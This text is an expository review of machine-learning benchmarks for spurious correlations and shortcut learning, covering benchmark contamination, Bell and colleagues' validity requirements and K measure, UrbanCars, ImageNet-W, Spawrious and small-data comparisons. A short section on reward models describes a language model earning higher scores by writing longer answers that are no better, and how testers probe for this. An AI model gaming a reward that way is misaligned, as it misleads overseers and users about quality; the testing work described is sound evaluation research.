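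This shows what exposure could do, but it doesn't establish that the GPT models were exposed. Newer models did better on CLADDER, which could be because they had seen more of its data or because they had become better at reasoning. Clarke and colleagues also used CounterBench, a separate set of causal questions with similar phrasing. Every GPT model, including GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is about chance. The random forest scored 79.1%, and the four open models scored between 59% and 72% after training on 4,000 CLADDER examples.

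These results support the contamination explanation less than they seem to. If the GPT models had learned the same patterns from CLADDER, those patterns should have helped them on CounterBench too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also did equally badly, which is odd and could be due to a problem with the one-word answer format or the answer key.

A more direct test for contamination compares a model's scores on a public benchmark with its scores on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) found that models did better on public mathematics questions than on equivalent unpublished ones. The gap was related to how readily a model could reproduce the public examples.

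### Models that score other models

Developers often train a language model with a **reward model**, which gives each answer a score that the language model learns to raise. If the reward model relies on length, the language model can earn higher scores by writing more, whether or not its answers improve. A tester who doesn't know which human judgements the reward model learned from can still edit an answer and compare the scores:

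change in score = r(q, edited answer) − r(q, original answer)

where r is the reward model and q is the question. To test for reliance on length, the tester adds sentences that repeat what the answer has already said. To test for format, the tester turns a paragraph into a bulleted list with the same content, and for wording, replaces plain phrases with more confident ones. A consistent rise in the score would show that the edit itself earns reward.

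The edits must not change the quality of the answer, which is hard to ensure. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and more confident wording can make an uncertain claim false. Pairing a short correct answer with a long incorrect one avoids part of this difficulty, because the correct answer should get the higher score whatever its style. The tester also needs pairs in which the long answer is correct, because otherwise a reward model that always rated short answers higher would pass every test.

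## Do the benchmarks agree with one another?

The benchmarks often disagree. A method for reducing reliance on spurious cues can rank first on one benchmark and near the bottom on another.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, and released the comparison as SubpopBench. The methods helped with some kinds of group difference but not with others. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, used the SubpopBench scores to check whether the methods rank similarly across datasets. By their count, the scores cover 22 methods. Results on Waterbirds agreed only mildly with those on CelebA, in which the label is hair colour and the cue is gender. They correlated negatively with results on NICO++, a set of photographs of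 objects, plants and animals in six contexts such as grass and water. Last-layer retraining (DFR) had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and the second lowest on NICO++.

Some of this disagreement may be noise. Across two later tables by Bell and colleagues, three methods score 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% on NICO++. These scores equal 15, 16 and 17 correct answers out of 45, which would fit a worst group of 15 pictures tested over three training runs. If so, the best method beats GroupDRO by two answers. The winner on Waterbirds isn't stable either. One of those tables lists it as LISA, which blends pairs of training examples. But Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement in WILDS, a separate collection of benchmarks, so the problem isn't confined to one noisy dataset.

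### Three requirements

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of mitigation methods:

- Ordinary training must fail on some group. They measure this by the standard deviation of a network's accuracy across groups.
- The benchmark must separate the methods. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- The benchmark must agree most with benchmarks that are similarly difficult because of a spurious correlation. This is a form of **convergent validity**, the principle that two tests of the same thing should give similar results.

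*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular tests on new kinds of data contain no harmful change in a spurious correlation, which would explain why ordinary training often performs best on them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give another explanation in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Pooling varied test examples can hide failures caused by spurious correlations, which may appear only when someone separates the examples.

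### Measuring difficulty with K

Applying the third requirement means measuring how much a spurious correlation adds to a task's difficulty. Researchers often use mutual information, which measures how strongly the cue and the label go together in the data, but not how easy each feature is to learn. It would be the same for both versions of Murali and colleagues' clothes pictures, although the network relied heavily on the cue in only one.

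Bell and colleagues instead train two networks. One gets ordinary training. In the other's training, each example has a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, so one waterbird on land counts as much as about 62 landbirds on land. They then compare how well the two networks explain the worst group in the test set:

K = log [ P(labels | pictures, reweighted network) / P(labels | pictures, ordinary network) ]

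For example, a worst group might contain three pictures. The ordinary network gives their correct labels probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and the reweighted network gives them 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of all three labels together is the product, which is 0.01 for the ordinary network and 0.24 for the reweighted one. The ratio is 24, and its natural logarithm is 3.18.

The printed formula doesn't divide by the number of pictures. With six such pictures instead of three, the same networks would give a K of 6.36, twice as high, while the average per picture would stay at 1.06. The published values are almost certainly averages. Waterbirds has a K of 1.32. If that were a sum over hundreds of test pictures, reweighting would have raised the probability of the correct label by less than 1% on a typical picture. If it is an average, reweighting made that probability about 3.7 times as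 high.

When Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds, K rose as intended if they strengthened the correlation between bird and background or added noise to the birds, and fell as intended if they added noise to the backgrounds. K stayed nearly the same when they replaced the reweighted network with one trained by GroupDRO (the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.97) and when they changed the learning rate or batch size (correlations above 0.9). It became less reliable when they flipped some of the cue labels at random.

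However, a low K could mean either that the cue matters little or that reweighting failed to reduce the network's reliance on it, for example because the network memorised the few rare pictures. The check with GroupDRO doesn't show which explanation is right, because GroupDRO also works by reweighting.

### Which benchmarks pass?

These are six of the 11 benchmarks in the comparison. The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points.

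| Benchmark | Label; cue | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird; background | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | Blond hair; perceived gender | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment; identity group | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| NICO++ | Object; context | −0.47 | 11.1 | 5.8 | about 0.3 |
| ImageNetBG | Nine broad classes; background | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
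| MultiNLI | Entailment; negation words | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

(For NICO++, the spread across methods comes from SubpopBench's published scores, and the slope from its place in a table sorted by slope.)

The test of convergent validity is the slope, which is how much a benchmark's correlation with others falls for each point of difference in K. CelebA's K is 1.07 higher than Waterbirds', so the fitted line for Waterbirds predicts that its correlation with CelebA is about 0.44 lower than its correlation with a benchmark of equal K. A slope near zero means that agreement is unrelated to K.

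ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. It consists of unedited pictures from ImageNet-9, and SubpopBench has no background labels for them, so the methods use the class labels instead. Its "groups" are therefore classes, and ordinary training does about equally well on all of them. This result doesn't count against ImageNet-9's original test, which moves objects to new backgrounds.

MultiNLI meets the first two requirements and fails the third, but the evidence for that failure is weak. Bell and colleagues calculate K with BERT for text and ResNet-50 for images, and they say the two sets of values can't be compared. Since MultiNLI and CivilComments are the only text benchmarks, MultiNLI's slope must depend mostly on comparisons with image benchmarks. Bell and colleagues also stress that they object only to using MultiNLI to test for spurious correlations, which its creators did not design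 it to do.

Bell and colleagues give no cut-off for a pass. MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the cue is an indoor or outdoor scene, passes with a spread across methods of 2.95 points, while ImageNetBG fails with 2.16. Another of their datasets, of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, shows that the first two requirements aren't enough. A simple classifier could not tell the regions apart, so region could hardly serve as a shortcut, yet they judge that the dataset passes both requirements, with spreads of 6.5 and 3.0 points.

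The high slope for Waterbirds is probably due in part to Citybirds, a copy that Bell and colleagues made with urban and rural backgrounds. The two datasets share the highest slope in the table. They have the same K and almost the same task, so each gives the other a close match at zero distance.

Bell and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark, even though it does well on their measures. They object to its gender labels, which record an annotator's judgement of whether each person is male or female.

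### Choosing a benchmark by K

Bell and colleagues suggest that a developer choosing a method for a new dataset calculate the dataset's K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this advice on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new one. They compared it with using the method that had the best average over all benchmarks (GroupDRO) or over the valid ones (ReSample, which draws training examples to balance the groups). The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

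| New dataset | Best on all benchmarks | Best on valid benchmarks | Best on closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Coloured digits | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| Dollar Street (household objects) | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 |

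Bell and colleagues count five wins on eight datasets for the closest benchmark's method, but one of them, on NICO++, is a tie with ReSample. Averaged over the eight, the method beats GroupDRO by only about 0.3 points and trails ReSample by about 0.5. The shortfall against ReSample comes from MetaShift. Its closest valid benchmark was the coloured digits, whose K was 0.62 higher than MetaShift's, so even the closest benchmark may not be close enough to help.

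Simply leaving out the invalid benchmarks has a slightly better record, since ReSample beat GroupDRO on six of nine datasets. Bell and colleagues also found that GroupDRO, ReSample, reweighting and CRT did consistently well across benchmarks. A developer who can't calculate K could reasonably start with one of these.

Both the tests and K require group labels, which many real datasets lack. Bell and colleagues add that a benchmark can meet a requirement and still fail their test of it, because a few outliers can distort a standard deviation. K was low for Dollar Street, a set of pictures from different regions of the world. Bell and colleagues question whether methods designed for spurious correlations are the right way to fix a model that does worse on pictures from outside the West.

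### Salient ImageNet, SpuCo and CheckList

Bell and colleagues did not examine Salient ImageNet, SpuCo or CheckList. They cite the SpuCo paper only as related work.

SpuCo would be the easiest to add because it has group labels and compares training methods. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on SpuCoAnimals, Joshi and colleagues published eight group accuracies with a standard deviation of about 35 points. The worst-group accuracies of the seven methods they tried without augmentation have a standard deviation of about 14 points. Both figures are well above those for Waterbirds, so SpuCoAnimals would probably meet the first two requirements. Testing the third would require calculating K and running the same methods on SpuCoAnimals and other benchmarks with one kind of network. The ResNet-50 that Bell and colleagues used had already been trained on ImageNet, the source of the SpuCoAnimals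 pictures, so a fair test would need other starting weights and new values of K for every benchmark.

Salient ImageNet and CheckList compare trained models, not training methods, so the requirements need rewording. Ordinary models must fail, and both tests have shown such failures. The scores must separate models, and relative core sensitivity does. The rankings must also agree with those of other tests for the same kind of cue, and the evidence on Salient ImageNet is mixed. Its results partly match those from RIVAL10, but the spuriosity rankings put CLIP near the top, even though they use the same neurons as Salient ImageNet. Calculating K for CheckList would require training data labelled for each tested behaviour, such as whether a negation comes at the end of the sentence.

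Testers could also compare model rankings without K. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does this for general AI benchmarks, checking whether benchmarks assigned to the same concept rank models more alike than benchmarks assigned to different concepts. It excludes four of its 56 benchmarks because their scores were saturated and four because they were sensitive to answer format. Answer format would matter for CheckList too, since it probably caused ChatGPT's low reading score.

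### When reducing one shortcut strengthens another

Waterbirds has one planned cue, so it can't show whether a method has only moved a network from one shortcut to another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, which has two. Each picture shows a car against a background, such as an alley or a forest road, with another object to its right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the car's class in 95% of the training pictures. The two cues are independent within each class, so both match in 90.25% of pictures and neither does in 0.25%.

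The table shows accuracy on the usual mix of pictures and the change, in percentage points, when one or both cues are misleading. "Subsampling" means discarding pictures until the labelled groups are equal in size.

| Training | Cue labels used | Usual mix | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| GroupDRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
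| GroupDRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Subsampling with object labels removed the network's reliance on objects but made it far more dependent on backgrounds. This would have scored as a complete success on a benchmark with objects as its only cue. Using both sets of labels solved the problem but left very few pictures, because all eight groups had to be the same size.

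In the first row, ordinary training lost 69.2 points when both cues were wrong, far more than the two separate losses combined (26.5 points). When only one cue is wrong, the other largely makes up for it. A test that alters one cue at a time, such as an invariance test that changes a single word, can therefore greatly underestimate a model's reliance on cues in general.

The result can even depend on how long a network trains before a method uses it to infer the groups. After one pass through the training data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background label 82.6% of the time and the object label 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. EIIL, which infers the groups from such a network, lost 4.2 points on wrong backgrounds and 24.7 on wrong objects using the network from the first pass. With the network from the second pass, it lost 21.5 and 6.8 points.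 If a test had only one of the two cues, the better time to stop training would depend on which cue it was.

#### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of its validation pictures of cartons do. To make their test set, ImageNet-W, they added a similar transparent watermark to every picture in ImageNet's validation set. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 percentage points across all the models they tested.

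That loss overstates reliance on the shortcut. The ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so mistaking other objects for cartons probably explains less than a third of its 26.7-point drop. The watermark may also hide the object or disturb the network in other ways, as added noise can. The ResNet-50 recognised actual cartons 40 points more often with a watermark, which is better evidence that it relies on the shortcut.

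On ImageNet, the trade-off between shortcuts is much less clear than on UrbanCars. Training on pictures with altered textures reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy loss on unfamiliar textures by 5 points and raised the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the 6-point increase amounts to three pictures. Training with watermarks increased the background gap by only 0.15 points. The trade-off is clearer in a large model called SWAG. With only its final layer trained on ImageNet, SWAG lost about 20 points of accuracy on drawings and other renditions of objects, while an ordinary transformer of the same design lost 50. But SWAG's background gap was 10.4 points, almost twice the ordinary transformer's 5.4.

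### Pairing cues with classes

Rankings can differ even when the classes and backgrounds are the same, depending on which backgrounds are paired with which classes. *Spawrious* has 152,064 generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. In its one-to-one version, each breed has its own usual background, and the test shows it on another breed's usual background. In the many-to-many version, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two share another, and the test swaps the pairs. Each version has three levels of difficulty, which differ only in the choice of backgrounds. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

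| Method | One-to-one: easy, medium, hard | Many-to-many: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.5, 76.6, 71.3 | 83.8, 53.1, 58.7 |
| GroupDRO | 80.6, 76.0, 77.0 | 80.0, 61.0, 60.9 |
| CORAL | 89.7, 81.1, 79.7 | 81.3, 65.2, 68.0 |

Ordinary training beat both other methods on the easy many-to-many version and lost to both on the medium one. (CORAL penalises differences between the features a network computes for different parts of the training data.) The two versions had the same kind of correlation and differed only in which breeds were paired with which backgrounds. The researchers chose the difficulty levels by how well ordinary training did, and they don't explain why some pairings are harder.

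The ranking of methods also depends on the network. Of the six methods in the study, MMD-AAE had the best average with a ResNet-18, at 71.9%. With a ResNet-50, its average was 70.2%, tied with ordinary training for last.

### Are the benchmarks too biased?

In most of these benchmarks, every example carries a cue that strongly suggests one label. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that real data are different. They describe a dataset by two numbers. The **magnitude** of a cue measures how far the mix of labels among examples with that cue departs from the mix in the whole dataset:

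magnitude(a) = KL( P(label), P(label | cue = a) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two mixes are the same. The **prevalence** is the share of examples that have at least one cue with a magnitude above a chosen threshold. With two equally common labels, a cue that accompanies one of them 95% of the time has a magnitude of 0.83. At a threshold of 0.1, a cue counts toward prevalence once it accompanies one label about 71% of the time.

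At that threshold, every example in the benchmarks had a biased cue, a prevalence of 1. The prevalence was 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a collection of photographs, and 0.15 for race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants. These figures cover only two datasets and one suspected cue in each. A photograph contains many possible cues, so the share of photographs with at least one biased cue could be much higher.

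The difference matters because it can reverse a method's apparent value. Kuang and colleagues tested LfF ("learning from failure"), which gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. These are accuracies on balanced test sets of coloured digits:

| Correlation in the training data | Ordinary training | LfF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% |
| Weak, few examples | 91.7% | 69.7% |
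| Strong, few examples | 89.8% | 63.3% |
| Strong, all examples | 53.4% | 64.6% |

LfF helped only in the last row, the situation most benchmarks represent. Kuang and colleagues explain that when few examples carry the cue, the biased network learns the core feature from the rest. LfF then gives little weight to the examples without the cue, although they are the most useful. JTT's results also differ across benchmarks. It raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 73.1% on CelebA and from 50.9% to 59.5% on CivilComments, but lowered it from 76.4% to 73.0% on MultiNLI.

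### Small datasets and a recent comparison

Group size can also change the ranking. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods on nine versions of five datasets. To mimic the scarcity of data in medicine, they gave most versions 800 training pictures, with only eight in each rare group. In the symmetric versions, each class has its own value of the cue in 98% of its pictures, whereas in the asymmetric versions only one class is tied to the cue. The table shows accuracy averaged over the groups, in per cent, for four of the methods.

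| Dataset; cue | Uncorrected | DFR | GroupDRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark squares; background, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Blond hair; gender, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colours, symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colours, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
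| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

RR-ClArC, which penalises a network for responding to the cue, was the best method on the symmetric cancer data and the worst on the asymmetric version, although the task and the cue were the same. CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine cases. It edits pictures so that the network's answer changes, a teacher checks whether the true label has changed too, and the network is trained on the pictures whose true label hasn't.

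CFKD's lead deserves some caution. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which gave it information the other methods lacked, and Bender is one of CFKD's inventors. The choice of settings was also unreliable for the methods that used group labels, because most validation sets had two pictures in each rare group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. GroupDRO did slightly better on the symmetric squares with automatically generated group labels than with the true ones (64.2% against 61.3%), which Delzer and Bender take as a sign of this problem.

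The results for DFR, the best method on Waterbirds in SubpopBench, show how much the number of rare pictures matters. It gained 1 point on the symmetric squares, where it had 32 pictures for retraining the final layer, and 10 points on the follicles, where it had 372. The network had already memorised the 32 pictures, so it could learn little more from them. DFR's inventors recommend using pictures that the network hasn't trained on, but Delzer and Bender gave every method the same small training set.
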